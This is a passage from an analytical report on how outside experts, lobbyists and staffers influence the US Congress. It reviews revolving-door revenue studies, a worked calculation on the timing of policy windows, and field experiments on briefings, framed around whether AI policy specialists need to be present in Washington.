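
All of these theories leave open whether the experts will know what to ask for. David Collingridge, a British scholar, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A government can change a technology's direction fairly easily while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have built factories and customers have changed their habits, so changing direction is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s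 that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from the roads.

The dilemma weakens the case both for waiting for a crisis and for acting early. Nuclear power's critics got their burst of attention after governments and companies had already spent billions of dollars on it. Specialists who act early, however, might use their one chance to pass an AI law aimed at a problem that turns out to be minor.

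Collingridge advised worrying less about predicting harm and more about keeping decisions easy to correct. For AI, that favors measures that would help officials learn and change course, such as accident reporting, expert staff in government and rules that expire unless Congress renews them.

Experts often know something about a technology's risks before it spreads, and governments have reversed some very entrenched technologies, so the dilemma is less absolute than it can sound. Governments removed lead from gasoline and phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But both reversals took years, and the harm had already begun.

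### Where the theories disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over whether experts can change what officials want. Haas thought they could. Hall and Deardorff thought legislators' positions on most issues are hard to change, so lobbyists do better to take them as given. If Hall and Deardorff are right, a specialist who befriends ten sympathetic senators may get more bills, better amendments and tougher questions at hearings, but no new votes from the other side. That would be a serious limitation in the Senate, with its 60-vote threshold.

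A specialist can also influence wavering legislators indirectly, by giving allies a count of likely votes and telling them what worries the waverers, so that the allies can persuade their colleagues. Hall and Deardorff point out that a study comparing legislators' votes with their lobbying contacts would miss this effect, because the specialist might never have met the senator whose vote changed.

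Both theories could also be right at different times. Haas expected experts to have more influence when an issue is new and officials have no firm views on it. Hall and Deardorff's account becomes more plausible once parties and donors have taken sides. This suggests that specialists should spend more time on undecided offices early on and more on allies later. They could check whether early briefings work by comparing undecided members who had one with similar members who did not. If the briefed members sponsor bills or change their votes more often, Haas's theory gains support.

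The theories also differ on how much it matters that experts live in Washington. The case for living there is strongest under the legislative subsidy theory, because the most effective help involves working closely with staff, often at short notice. An epistemic community can spread its ideas through journals and conferences, so many of its members could live elsewhere. In Kingdon's theory, policy change requires a good proposal and someone to promote it at the right moment, but the person who writes the proposal and the person who promotes it can live in different cities.

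### A worked example on timing

A new group can miss a policy window if it starts too late to earn officials' trust before the window opens. To illustrate with assumed numbers, not estimates, suppose a policy window on AI has a 15% chance of opening each year, and a new group needs two years to earn that trust. The chance that at least one window opens before the group is ready is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. The chance that at least one opens in years three to ten is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%. Both can happen, since a group that misses one window may get another.

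The results change a good deal with the assumptions:

| Yearly chance of a window | Years to earn trust | A window opens before the group is ready | A window opens between then and the end of year ten | The first window opens after the group is ready, by year ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 10% | 34% | 30% |
| 5% | 4 | 19% | 26% | 22% |
| 15% | 2 | 28% | 73% | 53% |
| 15% | 4 | 48% | 62% | 33% |
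| 30% | 2 | 51% | 94% | 46% |
| 30% | 4 | 76% | 88% | 21% |

If a group can use any policy window, starting a year late does not hurt its chances much. If it needs two years to earn trust and a window has a 15% chance of opening each year, the delay lowers its chance of being ready for a window by year ten from 73% to 68%. The drop is even smaller when windows are very common, because another will soon open, or very rare, because there may be none to miss.

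Moving early matters much more if only the first window counts. A year's delay then lowers the chance from 53% to 42%, or from 46% to 31% if windows have a 30% chance of opening each year. First windows may be especially important. Baumgartner and colleagues found that institutions created during a burst of attention often last long after it ends, and Collingridge's work suggests that the technology becomes harder to change in the meantime.

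How long it takes to earn trust also varies between people. Someone whom officials already trust, as Bob Dole trusted Robert Greenstein in 1981, could use a window in the first year. If a window has a 15% chance of opening each year, that person would have an 80% chance of seeing at least one in ten years. A new organization might therefore gain more by hiring one respected former official than by sending several strangers to Washington early.

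The example treats each year as independent, which is probably wrong. Pressure for a law may build over time, or Congress may pass one and lose interest for a decade. Trust can also disappear when a staffer leaves or a party loses its majority.

More importantly, a group can be ready for a window and still fail to change policy. If a trusted group succeeds in one window out of ten, its chance of at least one success by year ten is about 11%, not 73%. Earning trust in one year instead of two would raise that chance to about 13%, while doubling the success rate, perhaps with a better proposal or a more powerful ally, would raise it to about 22%.

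## Statistical studies of expertise, connections and money in Congress

No public record shows which experts a senator trusts. But paid lobbyists have to report their clients, the issues they work on and the money involved, and researchers have used those reports to estimate how much knowing someone in Congress is worth. These connections are worth a lot to lobbyists, though it is much harder to show whether they change policy. There is almost no statistical evidence on whether an expert needs to live in Washington.

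### When a senator leaves

Congressional staffers often become lobbyists, a career path known as the revolving door. Clients who hire them could be paying for their knowledge of how Congress works or for the people they know there. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by comparing the revenue each lobbyist who had once worked for a US senator brought in before and after that senator left office.

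Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator retired. The drop was immediate and long-term, and it was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. It came to about $177,000 a year for each lobbyist, according to research quoted in the Cato Institute's *Economists can actually measure the value of insider connections*. The drop did not continue an earlier trend, according to the same research, which makes it less likely that these lobbyists were already losing business for some other reason. Since lobbyists still know how committees work after a former boss retires, the drop suggests that clients were paying for more than knowledge.

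This is strong evidence that clients pay for contacts, but it does not show that contacts account for 24% of a lobbyist's revenue and knowledge for the other 76%. After a senator leaves, the lobbyist still knows other people in Congress, and some knowledge also loses its value, such as knowing which compromises that senator would accept.

The study is much weaker evidence about influence, because revenue shows what clients will pay, and a company might pay a great deal for a meeting that changes nothing. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019) reviewed the research on lobbying in *Empirical Models of Lobbying* and concluded that measuring its effect on government policy was one of the main unresolved problems.

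The result supports Klein's claim about trust in one way, since knowledge evidently could not replace a relationship with a particular senator. But these lobbyists had built their relationships while working in government, as Robert Greenstein had with Bob Dole.

### Whether lobbyists follow people or issues

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied the whole federal lobbying industry from 1999 to 2008, about 37,000 people. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had given money to the politician's campaign. The median gift was only $500, and they treated giving as a sign of an existing relationship. This is a rough measure, since of 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress, only 39% had given to those relatives' campaigns.

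They then looked at politicians who changed committees. Suppose a congresswoman moves from a health committee to a defense committee. A lobbyist valued for knowing about health should keep working on health and find someone else to talk to, while one valued for knowing the congresswoman should take up defense. Connected lobbyists tended to follow the politician. Their overlap with the politician's new subjects was 17% to 77% higher than average, depending on the statistical controls. Only lobbyists from the politician's own party followed, and generalists followed more than specialists did.

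Politicians also seemed to want expertise. About 26% of the specialists connected to a politician belonged to the other party, compared with about 17% of the generalists. Bertrand and colleagues explain this with a theory that a politician learns more from two experts with opposite biases, because each can expose the other's exaggerations. The evidence is indirect, and specialists from the other party made up less than 8% of the lobbyists connected to a typical politician, compared with 59% for generalists from the politician's own party.

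Clients paid 8% to 10% more for a piece of lobbying work if the team included someone connected to a politician who dealt with the issue, and 3% to 5% more if it included a specialist. On an average contract of $63,200, a connection added roughly $5,000 to $6,300. The largest premium, about 20%, went to teams whose members had all worked in the White House. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated what each experienced lobbyist added individually, the premium for specialists disappeared.

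They also found that specialists did not earn more when Congress became busy with their issue. Generalists took on the extra work. Lobbyists tied to a political party, however, did earn more when that party was in power. The result for specialists gives AI experts reason to doubt that they will be in great demand after a disaster, and it fits Baumgartner and Jones's finding that newcomers flood into an issue during a burst of attention. Fees may be a misleading measure of demand here, though, since a nonprofit's experts charge Congress nothing.

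Bertrand and colleagues counted anyone who did at least a quarter of their work on a single issue every year as a "specialist", so a specialist didn't need scientific training. They noticed that large lobbying firms employed few people with technical training, even when the firms lobbied on biotechnology or nuclear energy. Their results are therefore poor evidence of how much Congress values people who understand how AI models work. Such people may be valuable partly because lobbying firms have so few of them.

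### Ties between staffers

When a congressional staffer becomes a lobbyist, former colleagues may matter as much as the former boss. In *Cashing In On Connections*, McCrain counted how many people who had ever shared a congressional office with a new lobbyist still worked in Congress. Lobbyists with 128 such ties brought in about $155,000 more in a year than lobbyists with 70, or roughly $2,700 for each extra colleague. The published version, *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018), concludes that these ties are the main reason former staffers are worth more as lobbyists.

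This comparison is less convincing than the one based on senators' departures, because someone with 128 former colleagues still in Congress may also be more sociable or better at the job. *Foot Out the Door*, a study of officials who leave government to lobby, warns that estimates of what makes a lobbyist valuable need to account for who chooses to become one. Still, McCrain's result matches practitioners' accounts that staffers do most of the reading and meeting.

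In *Exit Strategy* (2019), Shepherd and You identified 4,520 people who worked in Congress between 2001 and 2014 and later became lobbyists. Offices that employed these future lobbyists sponsored more bills and had more success in moving them forward, especially in the staffer's last term. They also met more often with lobbying firms, and the extra meetings were mostly with the staffers rather than the members. Shepherd and You think the staffers were showing future employers what they could do. To check this, they looked at staffers who had not planned to leave but lost their jobs when a member died or unexpectedly lost an election, and found no similar increase in activity at the end.

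A small AI nonprofit cannot offer many staffers a well-paid job, so a lobbying firm may get a meeting more easily even if its information is worse. Lobbying firms are also gaining contacts quickly. In 2025, 866 members and staffers left Congress to lobby, 60% more than in 2024 and the most on record, according to LegiStorm's *Revolving door in Congress* (2026). This count excludes some former officials who work for lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists. D'Este and co-authors found that a firm's revenue rose by 10% to 20% when it hired a well-connected former official who never registered.

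### How often the richer side wins

Researchers who judge whether lobbying changes policy by picking famous victories will get a misleading answer. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this problem by choosing issues at random. They drew organizations from lobbying reports, giving the busiest ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each what he or she had worked on most recently. The resulting 98 issues, from 1999 to 2002, ranged from famous ones, such as trade with China, to obscure ones, such as how much Medicaid should pay for social workers' visits to nursing home patients. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed every issue for four years.

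After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. The small number of modest changes supports the theory that policy moves in bursts, but the bursts were slow to arrive. On 62 issues, lobbying began before the two-year Congress in which the researchers first studied the issue and continued after that Congress ended.

They then asked how often the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted. The last column in this table gives approximate 95% margins of error, calculated from the number of issues.

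| Resource | Side with more of it won | Issues | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies who led committees or held senior posts in departments | 56% | 55 | 43–69% |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% | 40 | 40–70% |
| Number of members in its groups | 53% | 64 | 41–65% |
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 64 | 39–64% |
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 | 35–59% |
| Allies among party leaders or in the White House | 45% | 31 | 28–63% |

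None of these results is clearly different from a coin toss. They rule out the side with more money nearly always winning, but the sample is too small to rule out a useful advantage. If hiring more former officials than the other side raised the chance of winning to 60% or even 70%, a study of 40 issues might not detect it.

Baumgartner and colleagues give several reasons why money predicted so little. Rich groups often fought other rich groups. They also teamed up with poor ones, so both won or lost together. For example, drug companies and AIDS activists jointly lobbied for a program that buys medicine for uninsured patients. Wealthy interests may also have got much of what they wanted in earlier laws, in which case they only need to block changes to those laws.

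Very large advantages were rare. In twelve cases the side that wanted change had far more resources than its opponents, and policy changed in five of them (42%), almost exactly the rate for all 98 issues. Defenders of existing policy had such an advantage in seven cases and kept the policy in place in six. Resources did help in a more elaborate model that accounted for allies and opponents. For a side seeking change, moving from the bottom fifth to the top fifth in resources relative to its opponents raised the chance of at least partial success within two years from 17% to 32%. After four years the researchers could no longer detect any effect.

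The campaign to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills shows that a well-prepared group can still lose. Congress had introduced the tax in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups, including phone companies and consumer organizations, wanted to end it and had hired a former White House counsel. Nobody organized against them. The House passed their bill in May 2000 with only two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and put it off. Supporters then attached it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the time the next Congress met, the budget surplus had disappeared and the bill no longer had a chance of passing.

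### The president and the status quo

The president's administration made far more difference than money. If it was not pushing for change, defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping that policy for two years, according to the model. If it was, their chance fell to 29%. When the administration defended existing policy, the chance of changing it within two years fell from 24% to 6%. (The table's weak result for high-level allies lumps together party leaders and the White House, which may hide this effect.)

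Presidents probably prefer fights they expect to win, so some of the difference may come from their choice of issues. But they can also act without Congress. In 2000, Congress dropped a provision from a trade bill that would have let African countries use generic AIDS drugs without paying the patent holders. President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order, although the drug companies had more resources than the activists. The next administration can undo policies won this way. Soon after President Bush took office, his appointees reversed the Clinton administration's restriction on dumping mining waste.

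One ally in the right part of the White House may therefore help a small group of experts more than a dozen allies in Congress would, at least until the next election. Citizens' groups in the study had fewer allies among party leaders and White House officials than businesses did, but more among ordinary members of Congress and lower-level agency officials.

Defenders of existing policy have an advantage in Congress, which can work for or against AI specialists. Federal law contains few rules written for AI, so a company that opposes new ones usually only has to keep Congress from acting. But a federal law overriding California's AI rules would also be a change, so specialists who want to keep those rules would have the advantage.

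The study predates super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums and that some AI investors now fund. Nearly all the issues it examined involved existing programs or rules. Lobbying on a new technology may be less predictable because fewer interests have had time to organize.

### Whether groups can persuade legislators

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) reached a gloomier conclusion about money. They compared policy outcomes with the views of ordinary Americans, wealthy Americans and a few dozen powerful organizations, and found that ordinary Americans had little or no independent influence. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that both studies can be right. A few top organizations may influence policy through the positions they take, even though total spending on each side does not predict which side wins. If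 so, a small AI group might gain more by persuading one of those organizations to support its bill than by raising another million dollars.

In *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, Serlin and You (2025) estimated voters' opinions in each congressional district on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade, and compared them with the positions of the groups that lobbied the district's representative. Conservative districts tended to attract conservative groups, even in comparisons of the same legislator across issues and over time. This fits Hall and Deardorff's argument that groups mostly help legislators who already agree with them. If groups mainly paid opponents to switch sides, one would expect the opposite pattern.

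Lobbying affected votes only slightly, and it tended to bring them a little closer to what voters wanted. Legislators who received more lobbying on an issue were also more effective at moving bills on it. They may have become less effective on other issues, though that result depended on how Serlin and You set up the analysis. If that result is right, helping an office with an AI bill can take its attention away from other issues.

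Serlin and You had to guess who lobbied whom, because the law does not require groups to name the legislators they contact. Like Bertrand and colleagues, they used lobbyists' campaign donations as a clue. This method is reasonable, since a field experiment has found that donors get better access, but it would miss most academics and nonprofit researchers. The four issues they studied did not include AI, and voters' opinions on AI policy may be less settled, which could leave more room for persuasion.

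### Who testifies and what committees cite

Hearings show more directly where Congress gets its information. For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You collected records of 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witness appearances from 1960 to 2018. They found that different kinds of witness provided different amounts of analysis, and that party politics affected whom committees invited. A committee chair who wants to embarrass the president, for example, has reasons other than expertise for choosing witnesses.

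An invitation to testify is good evidence that an expert has access to Congress, but only weak evidence of influence. The committee chair may have invited an AI researcher because the researcher would say what the chair already believed.

Written citations show a similar partisan pattern. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (*Science*, 2025), Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang matched documents from congressional committees and think tanks with the scientific papers they cited. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled committees. Left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to do so as right-leaning ones. The two sides also cited largely different papers.

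A citation does not prove that anyone read the paper, let alone changed a bill because of it, and staff can use research without citing it. But the study gives specialists reason to doubt that publishing in a respected journal will earn them trust from both parties. They may do better with Republican offices if a former military officer or an executive explains the research.

### Living and sitting close together

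The early Congress offers the best chance to study the effect of living near someone, because most members left their families at home and shared boardinghouses in Washington. The political scientist James Sterling Young argued in 1966 that men who ate and lodged together also voted together, but they may have chosen housemates they already agreed with. In *Congress and Community* (2021), William Minozzi and Gregory Caldeira used records of where House members lived from 1801 to 1861. They tried to account for how members chose housemates and still found signs that living together brought members' votes closer.

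Modern studies can better avoid the problem that legislators choose their own neighbors, but their results differ. New members of the House draw lots to decide who picks an office first, which makes it partly random who their neighbors are. Jon Rogowski and Betsy Sinclair used this lottery in a 2012 study and found no evidence that having nearby offices affected how members voted or which bills they cosponsored. In the European Parliament, many members sit in alphabetical order within their party group. Nikolaj Harmon, Raymond Fisman and Emir Kamenica (2019) found that sitting side by side there made two members of the same group 7% less likely to vote differently.

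Proximity may matter more when people have to spend hours together, as housemates and seatmates do, than when they only work down the hall from each other. An outside expert in Washington is usually more like someone down the hall. Fellows and staffers who work inside a congressional office get much closer, and the valuable ties in the revolving-door studies also came from sharing an office.

These proximity studies all examine legislators, who already have votes and daily reasons to talk to one another. None of the research described here compares experts who moved to Washington with similar experts who stayed away, so it does not directly test Klein's claim about presence.

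## Field experiments on access and persuasion

Records of lobbyists' fees and donations cannot easily show whether a meeting changed anything, because groups choose whom to approach and legislators choose whom to see. An environmental group may donate to a congresswoman because she already votes its way, and she may meet its lobbyist for the same reason. Donations and meetings would then be correlated even if the money had no effect. If groups instead concentrate on the legislators most likely to desert them, lobbying may look useless even when it has kept several of them loyal.

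In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which real legislators will get, say, a briefing or an invitation to dinner. Any difference in party, ideology or seniority between the chosen legislators and the rest is then due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance would normally produce. Because legislatures are small, that difference can be quite large.

### Donors and ordinary constituents

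In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, sought more House cosponsors for a bill banning a chemical. In each of 191 districts, all held by the same party, it found around a dozen supporters who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to meet with their representative's office. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, turned this effort into an experiment. They sorted the offices into groups of three with similar representatives and picked one office at random from each group. CREDO emailed that office's scheduler to request a meeting with "local campaign donors". It sent the other offices the same email but described the attendees as "local constituents". Both descriptions were true, and neither email suggested that anyone had donated to that representative.

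The donors met the representative or the chief of staff in 12.5% of offices, and the constituents in 2.4%. If legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff also count as senior, the figures are 18.8% (12 of 64 offices) and 5.5% (7 of 127). Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

Calling people donors made much less difference to whether they got a meeting at all. About 48% of offices agreed to see people called donors and 43% agreed to see people called constituents, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Most of these meetings were with legislative assistants or local staff. Being called donors seems to have gotten people a more senior listener, although Kalla and Broockman could not tell why. The offices may have hoped for donations, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue.

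The trial provides almost no evidence about influence. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and several of their offices had never answered the emails. Six years later, *More than Mere Access* (Furnas, LaPira and colleagues, 2022) said it was still unclear how privileged access turns into influence.

These meetings took place in the representatives' home districts or by phone. That counts against a strong version of Klein's claim about presence, since 43% of offices agreed to meet people who had sent two emails without traveling to Washington. But those people could vote in the district, whereas an AI specialist in San Francisco is a constituent of only one representative and two senators, who may not sit on the relevant committees.

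### A restaurant or an office

In *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues tested whether the location of a lobbying meeting matters. A lobbying firm randomly divided California's legislators into three equal groups. It asked one group for a meeting in their capitol offices, invited another to a local restaurant, and did not contact the third. At each meeting, the lobbyist made the same request, that the legislator post on social media in support of a state policy.

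Legislators in the restaurant group posted their support more often than those in the other two groups, and lobbying in the office made no clear difference. *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' summary in Good Authority, puts the restaurant's advantage at more than 25 percentage points, while *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) puts it at 12. The figures may describe different groups, such as everyone the firm invited and only those who came, but neither account explains the discrepancy. California has 120 legislators, so each group had about 40, and 12 points would be about five people.

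The two accounts also differ on whom the lobbyist met. Camp and colleagues refer to staffers, while the researchers' summary mentions "the legislator or staffer". The lobbyist apparently met one or the other, and the researchers then counted the legislator's posts. If so, a dinner with a staffer could change what the legislator said in public, as one would expect if staff do most of the reading and meeting.

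Grose and colleagues suggest that people are more relaxed and less often interrupted in a restaurant. Accepting the invitation may also signal that both sides take the subject seriously. The effect was weakest on legislators whose views were far from the interest group's. This is less consistent with the idea that lobbyists convert opponents than with Hall and Deardorff's idea that they help their allies do more.

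The method is common. The same researchers surveyed lobbyists in ten states, and 90% of respondents said they had lobbied legislators in at least one social setting, though only about 5% of the lobbyists contacted replied. AI specialists could not simply copy the method in Washington, where congressional ethics rules have largely barred registered lobbyists from buying meals for members and staff since 2007. They can still get to know staffers at receptions, or over coffee if everyone pays for their own. Living nearby makes that much easier, so this trial gives some indirect support to the claim about presence.

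### The caucus intern

As a doctoral student, Adam Zelizer offered to work as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus in a Southern state legislature, an informal group of legislators interested in veterans' issues. He has never named the legislature. He told the Niskanen Center in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that the members were happy to have the free labor.

In 2015 Zelizer wrote one-page reports on 16 bills meant to help veterans. One bill concerned a state scholarship that stopped paying after a student had taken a certain number of courses. Students training to be military officers had to take extra courses, so they could lose up to a year of the money. In his report, he explained the rule, the proposed exemption, and the exemption's cost of at least $200,000 a year.

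For *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer offered one-on-one briefings to 76 legislators, and all of them accepted. He picked four bills at random for each legislator and covered them in a conversation of about 15 minutes. He found that legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap of about five points, because he could compare each legislator's response to briefed and unbriefed bills. The gap amounts to about one extra cosponsor for every 20 briefings on a bill or, since each meeting covered four bills, for every five meetings.

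One bill contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings described the bill critically. Among legislators he had not briefed on it, 93% voted for the bill. Support was about 17 points lower among those he had briefed. The sponsor had removed the error before the bill reached the floor, so the briefed legislators seem to have kept their doubts after the problem was fixed. Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact, which makes the result less reliable, but it suggests that legislators were responding to what he told them and not just to a friendly visit. It also suggests that an expert who warns an office about a flaw should tell the office when the flaw is fixed.

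The briefings had the most effect on legislators who often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. In a separate trial by Zelizer, a bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. Members became more likely to cosponsor and vote for the bills they had discussed, and cosponsorship rose most among those in the party opposite the sponsor's. For a bill that needs 60 votes in the US Senate, a discussion like that could help more than another briefing for its existing supporters.

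Information also spread between legislators who shared an office suite. Zelizer worked at a desk in one of these suites and noticed that the legislators' assistants talked all day. He repeated the trial in 2016, and across both years, briefing one legislator also made officemates more likely to cosponsor the bill. In his published estimate, the effect on officemates was about 60% as large as the effect on the briefed legislators, compared with nearly 80% in his dissertation.

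Something similar may happen in Congress. Christian Fong, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied members who joined a committee in the middle of a session. He told the Niskanen Center that after a member joined, colleagues who usually cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times per session on the committee's issues. Members were not assigned to committees at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, both findings give a small group a reason to brief the member whom others consult.

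### The same information from an advocate

Camp and colleagues report that Zelizer's 2016 trial also had a second messenger, a disabled veteran who raised money for other veterans and lobbied for them as a volunteer. He had once interned in the legislature, still went to the caucus's meetings, and had interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. The researchers randomly assigned 24 legislators to him, 29 to the caucus's staffer, who was again Zelizer, and the rest to neither. Both men gave the same information about four randomly chosen bills, face to face, and each met nearly all of his assigned legislators.

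Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer had briefed them on, 13.5% of those the advocate had briefed them on, and 16.3% when neither had briefed them. Much of the staffer's advantage of more than ten percentage points over no briefing was luck. His briefings happened to cover two bills unusually often that were popular with everyone and would have drawn many cosponsors without him.

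To correct for this, Camp and colleagues compared legislators who had heard about a given bill with those who had not. The staffer's effect fell to 4.0 points, and the advocate's was −1.2 points. With a standard error of 3.1 points, the true effect of the staffer's briefings could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to +10 points. Camp and colleagues conclude that information persuades legislators when a staffer provides it, but their adjusted result for 2016 is too uncertain to establish that by itself.

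The evidence for a difference between the staffer and the advocate is stronger with the 2015 trial included. In that trial, the same staffer gave similar briefings in the same legislature and had an effect of about five points. The weighted average of his two results is also about five points, which is six points higher than the advocate's result, with a margin of error from about one to eleven points. This calculation is rough, partly because it compares the advocate's results from one year with the staffer's from two. It suggests that the difference was probably real but may have been small.

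This result is some evidence against Klein's claim about trust. Legislators already knew the advocate, who had the kind of local relationships that Klein wants AI specialists to build, and his information was as good as the staffer's. The staffer was a graduate student from out of state, but he worked inside the legislature for a bipartisan caucus that had not endorsed any of the bills. Legislators may have discounted the advocate's briefings because they knew what he wanted. If so, AI specialists who move to Washington to work for advocacy groups may still have trouble persuading the people they get to know, and might do better by giving information to a staffer who can then brief the boss.

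An unpaid intern had this effect within a few months, which is encouraging for programs such as TechCongress and Horizon that place technical experts in government offices. But with only one staffer and one advocate, nobody can separate the effect of their positions from that of their personalities, and Zelizer may have just been better at explaining bills.

### Three trials by email

The other three experiments that Camp and colleagues report took place in a Northern state with a full-time, well-paid legislature. In 2016 and 2017 a private college's lobbyist asked more than 200 legislators to tweet their support for two items in the state budget. Each legislator also got a one-page research report on one of the two items, chosen at random. In 2016 legislators tweeted support for 1.4% of the items they had a report on and 2.9% of the others. In 2017, when the lobbyist also mailed the reports,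 the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%. In 2018 the president of a trade association of colleges wrote to about half of 196 legislators, and nobody in either half tweeted.

The differences in 2016 and 2017 are small enough to be due to chance. The 2018 trial could hardly have shown anything, since an effect of zero would look the same as an ignored request. The trials are also poor tests of relationships, because a mass email makes little use of the contacts both lobbyists had in the legislature. They do suggest that a good research report gains little from being emailed with a lobbyist's name on it.

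Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan (2020) in which phone calls from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill. Calls from constituents may have worked better. A nonprofit with a few well-placed supporters in a committee chair's district might therefore want them to call.

### Matching researchers with offices

The trial most like the work of an AI policy group in Washington concerned children and families. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested their own team's program during the 2019–20 Congress. They enrolled 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers and randomly chose which of them would take part fully.

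Program staff first asked each participating office what it was working on and what it needed to know. They then assembled researchers who knew those subjects, trained them to deal with Congress, and set up meetings. These offices could ask for fact sheets, hearing witnesses, or comments on a draft bill. The other offices received only links to public material, and the other researchers got ordinary training in how to engage with policy.

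After about six months, staff in the program's offices rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues. They did not rate it more valuable for direct use in writing policy or for defending a position. These answers came mostly from legislative assistants. They reported how useful they thought research was, which may not match how often they used it.

The researchers also read the bills the offices introduced. About 23% more of the program's offices than of the others had introduced a child or family bill with language about research. The two groups had not differed in the six months before the trial, and they were equally likely to introduce bills on the subject at all. This is some of the best evidence that outside experts can affect what Congress writes. But a bill counted even if it only called for a new study, so the result does not show that the bills were better designed. Crowley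 and colleagues also did not test whether more of them became law.

The program also kept researchers in contact with policymakers, while those who received only the ordinary training had less contact as the trial went on. Many experts probably give up because nobody in government seems to want their help. An organization that finds out which office has a question this month can save them much wasted effort, and most experts would not need their own contacts.

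Several of the same researchers later ran a trial with state legislators on health committees during the COVID-19 pandemic. Scott and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, found that legislators who received the program's research briefs published 24% more social media posts that used research evidence about COVID-19. Together with the college lobbyists' failure, this result suggests that written material can affect how legislators talk about a subject more easily than it can win their support for a particular measure. The pandemic may also have made legislators unusually eager for information.

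The group tested different emails in four quicker trials with state legislators, their staff and congressional staff. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and writing to people on the relevant committee helped most often, according to the Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative's *Advancing relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis*. Whether a legislator had mentioned the subject in public did not consistently predict interest in the emails.

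### Who spoke, where, and what changed

| Trial | Who made the approach | How | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla and Broockman | Campaign group | Emails asking for a local meeting | Meetings with senior officials | 18.8% for donors, 5.5% for constituents |
| Grose and colleagues | Lobbyist | Meeting in a restaurant | Posts of support | Up 12 points or 25, depending on the account |
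| Grose and colleagues | Lobbyist | Meeting in the capitol | Posts of support | No clear effect |
| Zelizer, 2015 | Caucus intern | One-on-one briefing | Cosponsorship | Up 5 points |
| Camp and colleagues, 2016 | The same intern | One-on-one briefing | Cosponsorship | Up 4 points, but uncertain |
| Camp and colleagues, 2016 | Citizen advocate | One-on-one briefing | Cosponsorship | No clear effect |
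| Camp and colleagues, 2016–18 | College lobbyists | Email and post | Tweets of support | No clear effect |
| Crowley and colleagues | Researchers, through a go-between | Meetings on request | Bills with language about research | 23% more offices |
| Scott and colleagues | Researchers, through a go-between | Research briefs | Posts using research | 24% more posts |

Lobbyists and advocates who asked for support in an office or by email had no success in these trials. Approaches worked when they came from someone without an obvious stake in the answer or took place over a meal. The intern's briefings were roughly office meetings, and they evidently changed minds, so the messenger probably matters more than the setting. No trial has compared an insider with a lobbyist when both make their case over a meal.

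Most of the persuasion trials took place in state legislatures, where members often have few staff and little time to study a bill. The Southern state had no registered lobbyists for veterans, so a one-page report could be the only analysis a legislator saw. A US senator's office working on AI will have heard from several companies and may employ someone who knows the subject well. Zelizer expects information to spread less on prominent or disputed issues, where legislators already know more. Rules for AI companies also have wealthy opponents, whereas few people oppose veterans' benefits or college grants.

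Several of the trials also left out the people who matter most. Zelizer excluded party leaders because they knew about his study. The college's lobbyist excluded them because he wanted to be sure of lobbying them rather than leave it to chance. If Klein is right that about seven people decide an issue, researchers have mostly measured the persuasion of everyone else. The lobbyist's insistence on reaching the leaders is modest evidence for Klein's view.

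All of the persuasion trials measured public positions or the wording of bills, and none showed that a law passed because of a briefing. In most of them the bill or budget item already existed, so its main terms were fairly settled. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is drafting a bill or deciding whether to give it a hearing. The trials were also short. They randomly assigned a meeting or a few months of help, whereas the trust Klein describes can take years to build and may be useful only once, in a crisis.

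No one randomly assigned where an expert lived or worked, either. An AI policy group could test part of the claim that presence matters by having the same specialist give the same briefing to 200 congressional offices, half in person and half by video, and then comparing how many in each group cosponsor the bill. If about 10% of offices would normally sign on, a trial of that size could reliably detect only a gap of about 12 percentage points or more, which is more than twice the effect of Zelizer's briefings. Briefing each office on several bills, as Zelizer did, would make smaller gaps detectable.

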